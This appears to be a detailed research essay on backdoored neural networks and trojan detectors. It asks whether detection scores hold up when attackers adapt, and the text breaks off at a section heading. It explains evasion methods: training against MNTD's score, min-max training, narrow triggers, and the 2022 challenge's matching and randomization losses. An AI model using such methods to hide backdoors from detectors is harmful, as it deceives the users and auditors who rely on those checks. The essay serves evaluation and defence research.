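# Evasive Trojans: Do Trojan Detection Scores Hold Up Against Attackers Who Adapt?

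## Trojaned networks, detectors and what a detection score measures

A trojaned (or backdoored) neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. This hidden behaviour is the trojan. An attacker can plant one while training the network or by altering a finished one. Attackers get the opportunity because training is expensive, so many users pay another company to do it or download a trained network and adapt it to their own task. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trojaned a classifier of US street signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was less than 1% below that of a clean network, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign.

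Trojan detectors take a network and return a score for how likely it is to contain a trojan. Researchers have compared them in competitions since 2019. The organizers train many networks, some clean and some trojaned, withhold the labels of a test set, and rank the detectors by how well their scores separate the two groups. The organizers also choose how to make the trojans, whereas a real attacker can study a detector and train a network to evade it. A standard trojan is planted with no attempt to avoid detection, while an evasive trojan is trained so that the whole network is hard to tell from a clean one. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which evasive trojans reduced existing detectors to chance, and detectors built by competitors then caught trojans of the same kind almost perfectly. Reconciling these results requires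 knowing what the detectors compute and what their scores average over.

### A trojaned digit classifier

An attacker might want a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, to output 4 on demand. He picks a trigger, such as a white square in the bottom right corner, stamps it onto some of the training images, relabels those images as 4, and trains the network on the altered collection in the usual way. The square predicts the label 4 more reliably than any pen stroke does, so the network learns it along with the digits.

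In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues ran this attack with a 4 × 4 pixel square on 28 × 28 pixel images. The trojaned network classified 98.54% of ordinary test digits correctly, against 98.88% for a clean network of the same design, and it gave the attacker's label on 99.90% of digits that carried the square. A buyer who checks the network on fresh digits will see only its accuracy on ordinary digits, since none of the buyer's digits has a white square in the corner.

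Triggers need not be patches. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, write the two common kinds with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger's pattern of pixel values, m is a mask equal to 1 at the pixels the trigger touches and 0 elsewhere, and α is the transparency. For a patch trigger, the mask covers a small block and α is 0, so the pattern replaces the original pixels. For a blended trigger, the mask covers the whole image and α is high; Xu and colleagues sampled it between 0.8 and 0.95. With α at 0.9, a mid-grey pixel of value 0.5 under a white trigger pixel of value 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The picture looks only slightly grainy.

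The digit example is an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger turns the output into 4 whatever the digit. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to another one, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. How well some detectors work depends heavily on which of the two the attacker chose. In both attacks, one trigger works on arbitrary images. This distinguishes a trojan from the better-known adversarial example, which is a small change computed for one image. That change has no effect on the next image and requires no tampering with the network.

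Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's chosen output. It was 99.90% in the digit example. Any claim of evasion has to include the ASR, because an attacker can always evade a detector by planting a trojan so weak that it rarely works, which would prove very little.

Specificity is the degree to which a trojan responds only to its own trigger and not to similar or random patterns. The simple recipe above does not train for it. The training images contain either a white square or no square, so the network can learn a much looser trigger, such as "bright pixels low on the right". Wang and colleagues found an example in a face recognizer trojaned by other researchers. The attackers' trigger covered about 3,480 pixels, but a pattern with a total mask weight of about 311, in a different part of the image, caused the same behaviour. A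 loose trojan like this gives a detector many patterns to find, which is why Mazeika and colleagues trained the trojans in their competition for high specificity.

### How detectors arrive at a score

Some defences screen inputs as they arrive or search the training data for stamped images. The detectors in these competitions get only the network and sometimes a few clean images, never an input that carries the trigger. Three approaches are the most common.

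**Trigger inversion** means searching for an input pattern that makes the network behave as a trojaned one would. Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, rests on the idea that a trojan is a shortcut. To make a clean network call every digit a 4, one has to repaint a good part of every image. In the trojaned network a 16-pixel square is enough. The method therefore treats each label in turn as a possible target and looks for the smallest patch that sends all the other images there, by minimizing

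classification error towards the label + λ × (size of the mask).

The search adjusts the weight λ so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the clean images. This produces one mask size per label, and the last step checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a network with five classes yields masks of 12, 60, 66, 70 and 76 pixels. The median is 66. The distances from it are 54, 6, 0, 4 and 10, and their median is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 8.9. The first label then has an anomaly index of 54 / 8.9, or about 6. Wang and colleagues flag any label on the small side with an index above 2. Their six trojaned networks all scored above 3 and the six matching clean ones all scored below 2, although in one face recognizer the method also flagged 23 labels that no trojan targeted.

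The cut-off at 2 is a convention. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and instead ranks networks by their largest anomaly index, which turns a yes-or-no test into a score. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on attacks against pretrained vision networks, still uses Neural Cleanse as one of its checks.

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested it in *ABS* on one type of image network and found that it caught every trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none beyond that. They were promoting a rival method, so the comparison may need to be discounted a little, but the drop in detection follows from how the search works. Once the trigger is as large as an ordinary feature, its mask no longer stands out.

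Their own method, ABS (artificial brain stimulation), tests individual neurons inside the network. It runs a clean image through, picks one neuron, holds the others in that layer fixed, and sweeps the chosen neuron's activation from low to high while recording the output for every label. A neuron becomes a suspect if some activation level raises one label far above the rest, whichever image is used. A neuron that raises two labels about equally probably encodes a feature the two classes share, so ABS ranks neurons by the gap between the most-raised label and the runner-up. To invert the trigger, ABS then searches for a small pattern that raises the suspect neuron's activation without changing its neighbours'. It stamps that pattern on held-out clean images, and the score is the share that flip to the suspect label.

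Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks. The trojaned networks scored between 77% and 100%, most of them at 100%. Clean networks usually scored much lower, but a few reached 80%. In those networks, ABS had recovered an antler-like pattern that caused most images to be classified as "deer". Nobody had planted the pattern. Most of the training photographs of deer showed antlers, and the networks had come to rely on them so strongly that antlers worked as a trigger. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that ABS assumes that the trigger works on inputs of every class and that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to produce the target label. They warn that more advanced attacks may break either assumption.

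**A meta-classifier** is a detector that learns from many labelled clean and trojaned networks instead of relying on such assumptions. The main one is MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), by Xu and colleagues. The defender first trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned practice networks, called shadow networks, on a small clean dataset. For each trojaned network, the defender draws the mask, pattern, transparency, target label and share of altered images at random from the formula above. The detector also uses ten queries, which are inputs that begin as random noise. A ten-class network returns ten numbers for each query, and the resulting 100 numbers, joined end to end, are the network's fingerprint. A small two-layer network takes the fingerprint and returns a score.

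Every step from query to final score is differentiable, so the defender can train the ten queries together with the small classifier to maximize the difference between clean and trojaned shadow networks. For MNIST, this preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Testing a new network then took under three milliseconds, while Neural Cleanse needed almost a minute. MNTD uses only the tested network's outputs for the ten queries, not its weights.

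MNTD also detected some kinds of attack that were not in its training data. All of its trojaned shadow networks had a single target label, but it still detected all-to-all trojans well. Even so, it was trained to distinguish clean networks from the trojans its owner simulated.

**Weight analysis** examines a network's parameters without running any inputs. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared clean and trojaned networks from TrojAI, a long-running US government programme of detection challenges. The average weight sizes of the two groups overlapped so much that using them for detection was no better than chance, although one might expect a network that reacts strongly to a small patch to have larger weights. When the researchers gave a standard learning algorithm the size of each weight tensor separately,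 it classified unseen networks with 64% accuracy, so the individual sizes carried information that the average did not.

Huster and colleagues treat every weight as a possible clue, select the 1,000 that individually best separate labelled clean and trojaned networks, and fit a linear classifier to them. If all the networks began as copies of one public network, subtracting that network's weights leaves only what later training changed. If they began from random values, the same hidden unit may sit in a different place in each network, so comparing weights position by position does not work. Sorting the values within each tensor avoids this problem but discards the positions. The method needs labelled networks with the same architecture as the suspect one and, like MNTD, learns from whatever trojans it is given.

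That choice can change a method's score substantially. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists one weight-analysis method that scored 0.90 in a round of image classifiers and 0.51 in a round of object detectors, where 0.5 is chance.

### AUROC

Those last two figures are values of AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure most leaderboards use. AUROC equals the probability that a random trojaned network scores higher than a random clean one, which is a more helpful definition than the one based on curves.

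Suppose three trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned network at 0.9 scores higher than all three clean ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The trojaned network therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the nine possible trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 78%. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that assigns scores at random gets 50% on average. A value well below 50% means that the detector tends to score clean networks higher than trojaned ones.

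The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six scores would leave it at 78%. It doesn't require a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores measure different things, such as an anomaly index and a share of flipped images. But anyone who uses a detector has to pick a threshold, and when trojans are rare, the number of false alarms at that threshold can matter more than the AUROC.

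### Average performance and worst performance

Averaging over pairs of networks has a further consequence. The trojaned networks in a test set come from somewhere, and the population they come from, with its triggers and training procedures, is the attack distribution. Write s(D, a) for how well detector D does against trojans made by attack a, whether as an AUROC or as the share caught at a fixed threshold. If a makes up a share P(a) of the test set's trojans, the leaderboard reports

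L(D) = sum over attacks a of P(a) × s(D, a).

Robustness is a different quantity. An attacker does not draw an attack at random from the organizers' list. He takes the one that suits him, from the set A of all attacks open to him, and what the defender can count on is

R(D) = the minimum of s(D, a) over all a in A.

Suppose that at its chosen threshold a detector catches 99% of type A trojans and 20% of type B, and that the test set's trojans are 90% type A and 10% type B. The detector catches 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 91%, of the trojans in the test set, but an attacker who picks type B is caught 20% of the time. If the organizers had included equal numbers of each type, the same detector would have scored about 60% on the leaderboard. Their choice of proportions changes the score but not the attacker's chance of being caught.

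In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse reached an AUROC of 92% on MNIST networks with patch triggers and a single target, but 51% on MNIST networks with all-to-all trojans. All-to-all trojans make every label a target, so no label has an unusually small mask. Against the same clean networks, a test set with nine single-target trojans for each all-to-all one would give an AUROC of about 88%. That score suggests a decent detector with room for improvement, but an attacker could reduce detection to near chance by using only all-to-all trojans.

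To belong in the set A, a network must pass the user's accuracy check and its trojan must have a high ASR. Within these limits, the attacker has great freedom. Gu and colleagues allowed the attacker to change the training data and the learning algorithm's settings, or to write in the weights by hand. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin argued that editing the weights directly gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning the training data. Most test sets contain no networks with hand-edited weights.

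R(D) can't be measured directly because nobody can list every attack in A. Experiments can only give an upper bound. If an attack brings a detector down to 55%, R(D) is at most 55%. If an attack fails, R(D) may still be low, because someone else may find a better one. A high leaderboard score doesn't show that R(D) is high either, because the score is an average, which can be far above the minimum when low-scoring attacks make up a small share of it.

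### Fixed detectors, retrained detectors and the word "white-box"

The formula for R(D) assumes a fixed detector, one that its owner leaves unchanged after the attacker adapts to it. The defender can instead respond with a retrained detector, which learns from labelled samples of the attacker's own trojaned networks. Each attack a then meets a detector D(a) fitted to it, and the worst case becomes the minimum of s(D(a), a) over a.

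The two tests can give very different results for the same trojans. An attacker who beats a fixed detector may have found a quirk of that one copy, which an hour of retraining would remove. Beating a retrained detector is usually harder, because the trojans must leave nothing that this type of detector can learn from the number of examples used in retraining. If a retrained detector catches the trojans, they differ from clean networks in some learnable way, but a defender who has never had a labelled sample from this attacker may be unable to find that difference.

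Authors blur the distinction by using "white-box" for both situations. In the adaptive test by Xu and colleagues, the attacker has white-box access to the defence. He knows MNTD's ten queries and every parameter of its classifier, so he can compute the detector's score for his own network during training and push it down. The organizers of the 2022 challenge also called their evasive track white-box, but there the defence gained the information, because their server trained MNTD on the networks each contestant had submitted. Xu and colleagues use the term in a third sense elsewhere in their paper, for a defender who can inspect a network's weights as well as query it.

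"White-box" means different things in different studies. Most experiments that attack one known detector are white-box in that the attacker knows the detector. Most of these keep the detector fixed, though in some the two sides retrain in turn. The 2022 evasive track is white-box in that the defender trains on the attacker's networks, at least for MNTD; its other detectors required no training. The proofs about undetectable trojans use "white-box" for a defender who can read every weight. In the final round of the 2022 competition, the competitors' own detectors scored trojans made with a method developed against the organizers' baseline detectors, so the attacker had not adapted to the competitors' detectors. Tests of leaderboard detectors on other populations of networks change only the attack distribution, with a fixed detector and no adaptive attacker.

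## Experiments that attack one known detector

An attacker who knows which detector a buyer will use can train a trojaned network until that detector scores it as clean. Each successful attack of this kind puts an upper limit on R(D), the detector's worst-case performance. Reported AUROCs after such attacks range from 0% to 97%. Most of that spread depends on what the attacker knows about the detector and whether the defender can adapt after the attacker does.

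### Training a trojan against MNTD

The inventors of MNTD attacked it themselves. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the attacker has an exact copy of its ten queries and its classifier. Ordinary trojan training minimizes a loss, L_train, which counts errors on clean inputs together with triggered inputs that fail to produce the attacker's label. The attacker adds MNTD's score for his own network, L_mal, and minimizes

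L_train + λ × L_mal.

A high L_mal means that MNTD classifies the network as trojaned. Because every step of MNTD is differentiable, ordinary gradient training can lower this score while the network learns its task. The constant λ sets the weight of evasion relative to accuracy and ASR. Xu and colleagues set it to 1 and found that the choice made little difference.

Xu and colleagues report that the resulting networks always evade MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy and ASR. The small loss is not very surprising, because MNTD classifies a network using only a hundred numbers, which come from images that no user would ever submit. A network with many thousands of weights can change those numbers without changing much else. However, they give no AUROC for this test, so it is unclear whether the evasive networks scored about the same as clean ones or far below them.

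### Hiding part of the detector

Xu and colleagues point out that a defender could keep the queries and the classifier secret, but they wanted a defence that would hold even if the attacker knew the whole method, so they built MNTD-robust. The defender draws the classifier's weights at random from a normal distribution and never trains them. He tunes only the ten queries, until the classifier separates his clean shadow networks from his trojaned ones. For the next detection task, he can draw new weights and tune the queries again while reusing the shadow networks, which take nearly all of the preparation time.

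The queries can be adjusted enough to make up for the classifier's random weights. Against ordinary trojans, MNTD-robust averaged an AUROC of about 96% over nine test sets of image, speech, text and tabular networks.

The attacker now knows the detection method but not the random numbers the defender used. He draws his own random classifier, tunes his own queries, and trains his network to evade this copy, hoping that the evasion carries over to the defender's version. It partly did, and the average AUROC fell to 89%. The lowest figure, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes), was 75.6%, down from 84.4%, and the highest was 97.3%. The largest drop was on MNIST networks with blended triggers, from 99.5% to 81.9%, while four of the nine test sets lost less than three points. All nine figures fall in the paper's table, although Xu and colleagues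 write that detection improved under attack in some cases.

MNTD-robust resists evasion because the attacker doesn't know the random draw. It isn't retrained, since its owner never sees a labelled example of the evasive trojans. The 89% figure therefore applies to a fairly weak attacker, one who practises against a single draw. Another attacker could practise against twenty draws at once, which would probably work better against a new one.

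### A detection rate of 0%

Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*, let the detector learn during the attack. Their networks classify MNIST digits and carry an all-to-all trojan, triggered by a 4 × 4 square anywhere in the image.

The trojaned network is trained in two stages. In the first, called knowledge distillation, it learns to reproduce all ten of a clean network's class probabilities on clean digits, not only the top answer. The second stage alternates between two steps. A small classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the trojaned network's outputs from the clean network's on images of random noise. Then the trojaned network changes its weights to increase the discriminator's error, while continuing to train on clean and triggered digits. This is called min-max training because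 the discriminator is trained to minimize its error and the trojaned network is trained to maximize it.

Distillation alone raised accuracy on clean digits from 91.9% for an ordinary trojaned network to 98.7%, but it also raised the detection rate slightly, from 96.3% to 99.4%. Presumably, imitating a clean network on digits helps little when the discriminator uses only noise. The detection rate fell to 0% after the second stage.

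The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in the defence's accuracy from above 96% to 0%, but the 0% covers only evasive trojaned networks. The same table gives a detection rate of 100% for clean networks, so the discriminator classified every network as clean. On an equal mixture of the two kinds, it would be right half the time. Reversing its verdicts would not help, because it would then classify every network as trojaned and still be right half the time.

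The AUROC confirms this, at 49.5% for the evasive trojans against 99.4% for the ordinary ones. Reversing the order of the scores would raise it only to 50.5%, because reversal turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Rajabi and colleagues also found no threshold that caught most of the trojaned networks without flagging many clean ones.

The result is also narrower than the headline claim. The evasive network classified only 90.2% of clean digits correctly, against 99.3% for the clean network. A buyer who tested it on fresh digits would find nearly one in ten wrong and would probably reject it, since networks routinely make only one or two mistakes in a hundred on this task. The ordinary trojaned network was almost as inaccurate, so evasion isn't the only cause. The evasive network's ASR was good, at 96.8%.

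The discriminator was also a simplified version of MNTD. In the published algorithm, it classifies networks by their outputs on random images, without the query tuning that gives MNTD much of its power. The trojaned network also updates after the discriminator in each round, so the attacker always moves last. After about round 20 of 30, the discriminator could no longer reliably identify both kinds of network. This is some evidence that the update order wasn't the only reason it failed, although a classifier with 20 hidden units may have had little room to improve.

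### When attacker and detector take turns

In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) modeled this contest as a formal game and measured the results after each side's move. Rajabi and two of MNTD's inventors were coauthors.

The detector is a function h that takes an output z of some network on a random input and returns the probability that the network is clean. Write E_T for the average over outputs of trojaned networks and E_C for the average over outputs of clean ones. The detector tries to maximize

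E_T[log(1 − h(z))] + E_C[log h(z)],

which is large when h is near 0 for trojaned networks and near 1 for clean ones. The attacker tries to minimize the same quantity plus his network's errors on clean and triggered inputs.

Sahabandu and colleagues prove that at the optimal solution of this game, the outputs of trojaned and clean networks have exactly the same distribution. The proof starts by holding the trojaned networks fixed and working out the best possible detector. If an output z has probability density q_T(z) among trojaned networks and q_C(z) among clean ones, the best answer is

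h*(z) = q_C(z) / (q_T(z) + q_C(z)).

This gives 1/4 for an output three times as common among trojaned networks as among clean ones. Against the best detector, the first part of the attacker's loss equals, apart from a constant, a measure of the distance between the two distributions (the sum of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average). That distance is zero only when the distributions are equal. The best detector then returns 1/2 for every output, so it does no better than chance. The same argument applies to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones.

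The proof's conclusion applies only "at the optimal solution". The proof minimizes the distance between the distributions separately from the errors on clean and triggered inputs, because the distance depends on random inputs and the errors depend on real data. But the same weights determine both, and the proof doesn't show that any network can minimize both at once, or that training in alternating steps will reach such a network if it exists.

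The theorem also covers only detectors that look at outputs for random inputs. It doesn't cover a defender who chooses inputs by searching for a trigger, or one who reads the weights. Sahabandu and colleagues claim more than this in their discussion, where they describe the solution as an equilibrium that no other defender can improve on, even though their game doesn't include those other defenders.

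The experiments can be used to check the theory. Sahabandu and colleagues ran 20 rounds against MNTD on four tasks: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) and a set of one-second spoken commands. "Attacker last" tests the final trojans against the detector from the previous round. In "detector last", the detector first gets one more round of training on those trojans.

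| Task and trigger | AUROC, ordinary trojans | AUROC, attacker last | AUROC, detector last | Clean accuracy, ordinary → evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| MNIST, blended | 100% | 0% | 83.1% | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% | 61.3% → 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.6% | 0% | 87.8% | 59.3% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% | 48.3% → 44.7% |
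| CIFAR-100, blended | 93.8% | 0% | 86.6% | 48.4% → 43.1% |
| Speech, patch | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% | 83.3% → 74.8% |
| Speech, blended | 99.9% | 0% | 75.3% | 83.1% → 74.1% |

If the networks had reached the theorem's optimum, every figure in the "detector last" column would be 50%, but seven of the eight are above 60% and five are above 78%. After 20 rounds, which took between 46 and 78 hours of training depending on the task, the trojaned networks still differed from clean ones in ways that MNTD could learn from labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, one further round raised the detector's score from 0% to about 88%, which counts against Sahabandu and colleagues' argument that a detector has too few parameters to keep up with a much larger network.

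They emphasize how far the retrained detector remains below its original performance, which is also a fair reading. Its average over the eight rows is about 74%, compared with 98% for ordinary trojans. Even a defender with labelled samples of the attacker's own networks, which most defenders are unlikely to have, would miss many trojans or raise many false alarms. The one retrained score below chance, 27.7%, is harder to interpret. A detector trained on these trojans should not rank them below clean networks, so its training may not have converged. That score is also for a network that lost more than eight points of accuracy.

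Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *POSTER*, a short conference version, describe the project as work in progress and its results as preliminary.

### When a detector can be turned around

An AUROC of 0% in the "attacker last" column means that every evasive trojaned network scored lower than every clean one, so reversing the detector's scores would give an AUROC of 100%. The zero of Rajabi and colleagues is different.

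An attacker who wants to go unnoticed should ideally aim for an AUROC of 50%, but Sahabandu and colleagues treat lower values as better evasion all the way down to 0%. Their attacks lowered it until the detector scored their trojaned networks as cleaner than any clean network, which is itself suspicious.

Permanently reversing the detector would make it fail on ordinary trojans. On MNIST, MNTD's AUROC for them would fall from 99.8% to 0.2%. A better rule would flag any network whose score is unusually high or low for a clean network, which would catch both ordinary trojans and those whose scores had overshot the clean range. An attacker who expected this rule could stop lowering the score once it fell within that range. The attacker controls the score closely enough that he could probably do this, but the experiment didn't require it.

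### Detectors the attack did not target

Sahabandu and colleagues also tested their trojans against Neural Cleanse, an extension of it called TABOR, and STRIP, which mixes an input with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. AUROCs fell for all three detectors. On MNIST networks with patch triggers, for example, Neural Cleanse's AUROC fell from 87.5% to 55.9%. They conclude that the attack succeeds largely regardless of how the detector works.

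The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because they added min-max training and also switched from trojans with a single target label to all-to-all trojans, on the grounds that such detectors aren't designed for them. Xu and colleagues had already found Neural Cleanse close to chance on all-to-all trojans that weren't trained to evade detection. Without a test of such trojans alongside the evasive ones, we can't tell how much the min-max training contributed, if anything. Neural Cleanse was also already weak on some of these tasks, with an AUROC of only about 57% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 trojans.

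### Trojans with a narrow trigger

An attacker who knows what a detector relies on may not need a copy of it. Trigger inversion relies on the low specificity of ordinary trojans, which respond to many rough approximations of their trigger. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) made trojans more specific, so that they no longer respond to most of those approximations.

Their method adds a second kind of altered image to the training data. The usual kind has the full trigger and the attacker's label. The second kind has a trigger with a random 20% masked out, and keeps its correct label. The network has to learn to give the attacker's label, such as "automobile", only when the trigger is complete. An attacker can do this just by supplying training data. One who also controls the training can add a term to the loss that pushes the network's internal representations of full and partial triggers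 further apart.

Qiu and colleagues measure the result with an index they call exclusivity, which corresponds to specificity:

exclusivity = 1 − (d / d_max)^k.

Here d is the size of the largest distortion of the trigger that still activates the trojan, d_max is the largest distortion that the range of pixel values allows, and the exponent k grows with the size of the trigger. For a 6 × 6 patch on CIFAR-10, exclusivity rose from 0% for the ordinary trojan to 85% with altered data alone and 87% with control of training. The exponent exaggerates this change, since d fell only from 7.76 to 6.68 and 6.36, or by 14% and 18%. The high exclusivity therefore doesn't mean that the trojan responds to almost nothing except its own trigger.

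This modest narrowing defeated Neural Cleanse, whose anomaly index stayed below the usual cut-off of 2 on all three image collections in the study. The patterns it recovered for the target label looked like those from a clean network. ABS failed as well. The patterns it recovered from ordinary trojaned networks flipped nearly all images to the target label, well over its threshold of 88%, but those from the narrow trojans did little better than those from clean networks. Narrowing the trojan barely affected the network's performance. Both versions of the CIFAR-10 network classified clean images about as well as a clean network, at just under 95%, and had ASRs of at least 99.98%.

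MNTD held up better. Its AUROC fell from 95.6% to 75.8% for trojans made with altered data alone and to 77.6% for those made with control of training. The first group's ASR in this test also fell, from 99.7% to 85.3%, so part of the evasion may come from a weaker trojan. The second group kept an ASR of 95.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a narrow trojan responds less to MNTD's queries, and the scores fit this explanation. Trojaned networks averaged 12.1 before the change and about 7.5 after it, still clearly above the 3.5 average for clean networks.

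None of these detectors was adapted to the attack. The obvious response would be to include narrow trojans among the networks used to train MNTD, but Qiu and colleagues didn't try this. The only countermeasure they designed specifically against their own attack adds random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. At the highest noise level they tested, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 69.8%, while the ASR was still 90.5%.

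Retraining might help, since the 2022 competition also used trojans with high specificity, and competitors' detectors caught them almost perfectly. A narrow trigger is hard to find by search, but training for it may leave other traces in the network.

### Detectors proposed since 2025

More recent papers often introduce a new detector and then test an adaptive attack on it. Several of these tests closely resemble the experiments on MNTD, but they neither confirm nor refute the earlier figures because they target other detectors.

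*Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports the most favourable result for a defender. Its detector, built for networks that process images and text together, looks for unusual similarity among the internal features of triggered inputs. The attacker knows this and adds a penalty on that similarity to the training loss. The paper tests several penalty strengths, with 75 trojaned networks at each. At one strength that the paper singles out, the unchanged detector still caught 97.5% of the trojaned networks, and the attack success rate (ASR) never fell below 97.5%. The detection rate is less informative without the number of clean networks flagged, and penalising one quantity is a weaker attack than following the gradient of the detector's whole score.

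DFBScanner, the detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), held up less well. An attacker can add a penalty on the parameters of the network's final classifying part, or take that part from a clean network and freeze it while training the rest. In tests on 240 trojaned networks per attack, both attacks evaded the detector to some extent. Freezing lowered accuracy and ASR more than the penalty did. Because both attacks act on parameters, they are part of the wider question of whether weight analysis can withstand an attacker who adapts.

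*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) includes an attacker who knows the exact detection method and trains a network to imitate a clean one, much as Rajabi and colleagues do in their first stage. By contrast, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which studies small sets of add-on weights for language models, assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector and calls robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem.

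Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Isolate Trigger* that none of six "evade-adaptive" attacks escaped their detector. The label refers to attacks that got past earlier detectors. One of the six is BadNets, a simple stamping attack from 2017 that makes no attempt at evasion. Results on attacks that weren't trained against the new detector don't show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

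A successful attack shows that some trojan beats a given detector. Even a long series of such attacks doesn't show that a single trojan beats every detector, because a different trojan may have beaten each one. On the CIFAR-10 patch trojans made by Sahabandu and colleagues, one version of MNTD had an AUROC of 0% and the next had 88.3%. Ruling out every detector would require a proof, and cryptographers have found such proofs only for specially constructed networks and under particular assumptions.

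## The 2022 evasive track: how the trojans were made and how far detection fell

The attacks that brought MNTD down to 0% trained their networks against MNTD. The organizers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge wanted trojans that would be hard to find even for detectors the attacker had never seen, so their method uses no detector during training. It starts from a clean network and adds the trojan while changing as little else as possible, to leave fewer differences for a detector to pick up.

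Mazeika and colleagues made most of the competition's trojans with versions of this method and asked contestants in the evasive track to improve on it. They described the method in a companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. Chinese reading notes on the submission, titled *论文阅读笔记*, cover its losses, detectors and reviewers' comments.

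The attacker in this work has more power than one who can only insert altered images into someone else's training data. According to the website of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), he releases a finished network on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. He runs the whole training process, so he can add any loss term he likes.

### Three losses that hide the trojan

The attacker minimizes

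L_task + L_trojan + L_evasion.

L_task measures the network's errors on clean images, and L_trojan measures how far the network is from assigning the attacker's label to triggered images. Training on these two terms alone produces a standard trojan. L_evasion combines three more losses, for matching, specificity and randomization.

The trojaned network f starts as a copy of a clean network g. The matching loss grows with the distance between their weights, θ_f and θ_g, and with the distance between the raw class scores, f′(x) and g′(x), that they give an image x. If f gives clean images nearly the same scores as g, its accuracy and confidence on those images are also nearly the same, so a detector can't use either to spot the trojan. Keeping the weights close to the original also leaves fewer signs of the trojan for weight analysis to detect.

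The loss is based on the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two collections are. Each way of pairing the members of one collection with the members of the other gives an average distance within the pairs, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the lowest such average. Suppose two clean networks had one weight each, 1 and 5, and two trojaned networks had 2 and 6. Pairing 1 with 2 and 5 with 6 gives an average of 1, while pairing 1 with 6 and 5 with 2 gives 4, so the distance is 1.

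Searching through all pairings would be slow, so the method pairs each trojaned network with the clean network it started from. The average distance over these pairs can't be lower than the true distance, so an attacker who gets it down to zero has made the two collections identical. The collections can also be identical when the average is above zero. If training turned the network with weight 1 into one with weight 5, and the network with weight 5 into one with weight 1, the collections would be identical although each network had moved by 4. The loss is therefore stricter than it has to be, but it takes little compute. According to *论文阅读笔记*, the paper rejects a loss based on generative adversarial networks, which would resemble the alternating training of Sahabandu and colleagues, because it would take too much compute.

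A defender can find a trojan that responds to the wrong triggers by stamping random triggers on clean images and watching for odd behaviour. To make the trojan respond only to its own trigger, a property called specificity, the attacker stamps wrong triggers on a few training images (16 for blended triggers, 10 for patches) and penalizes the difference between the outputs of f and g on those images.

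Earlier attacks trained the network to classify these images correctly. But clean networks sometimes misclassify images that carry a trigger, because a patch can cover the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. A network that always got such digits right would stand out. Training the network to copy a clean network's answers avoids this, since it learns the clean network's mistakes too.

The **randomization** loss corrects a side effect of the matching loss that the paper calls emergent coordination. Training with the matching loss tends to change the weights of different networks in similar ways. Each change may be tiny, but a detector with enough labelled examples can add up many of them.

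Suppose a detector uses 100 summary statistics of the weights, such as the mean and spread in each layer, and the trojan shifts each statistic by 0.2 standard deviations. One statistic gives an AUROC of about 56%, barely better than chance. But if the statistics vary independently, their sum differs between trojaned and clean networks by two standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to 92%.

The attacker therefore draws a random direction r for each network before training starts. The randomization loss pushes the change in the summary statistics to be small and to point along r. Because r differs from network to network, the changes tend to cancel out. In the example, the average shift over many networks would be close to zero, so a detector that adds up the statistics could barely separate trojaned networks from clean ones. Each statistic would still vary slightly more among trojaned networks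 than among clean ones, which a more complicated detector might pick up. The loss applies to summary statistics rather than weights because setting a direction for every weight would restrict training too much.

### How the method did against six detectors

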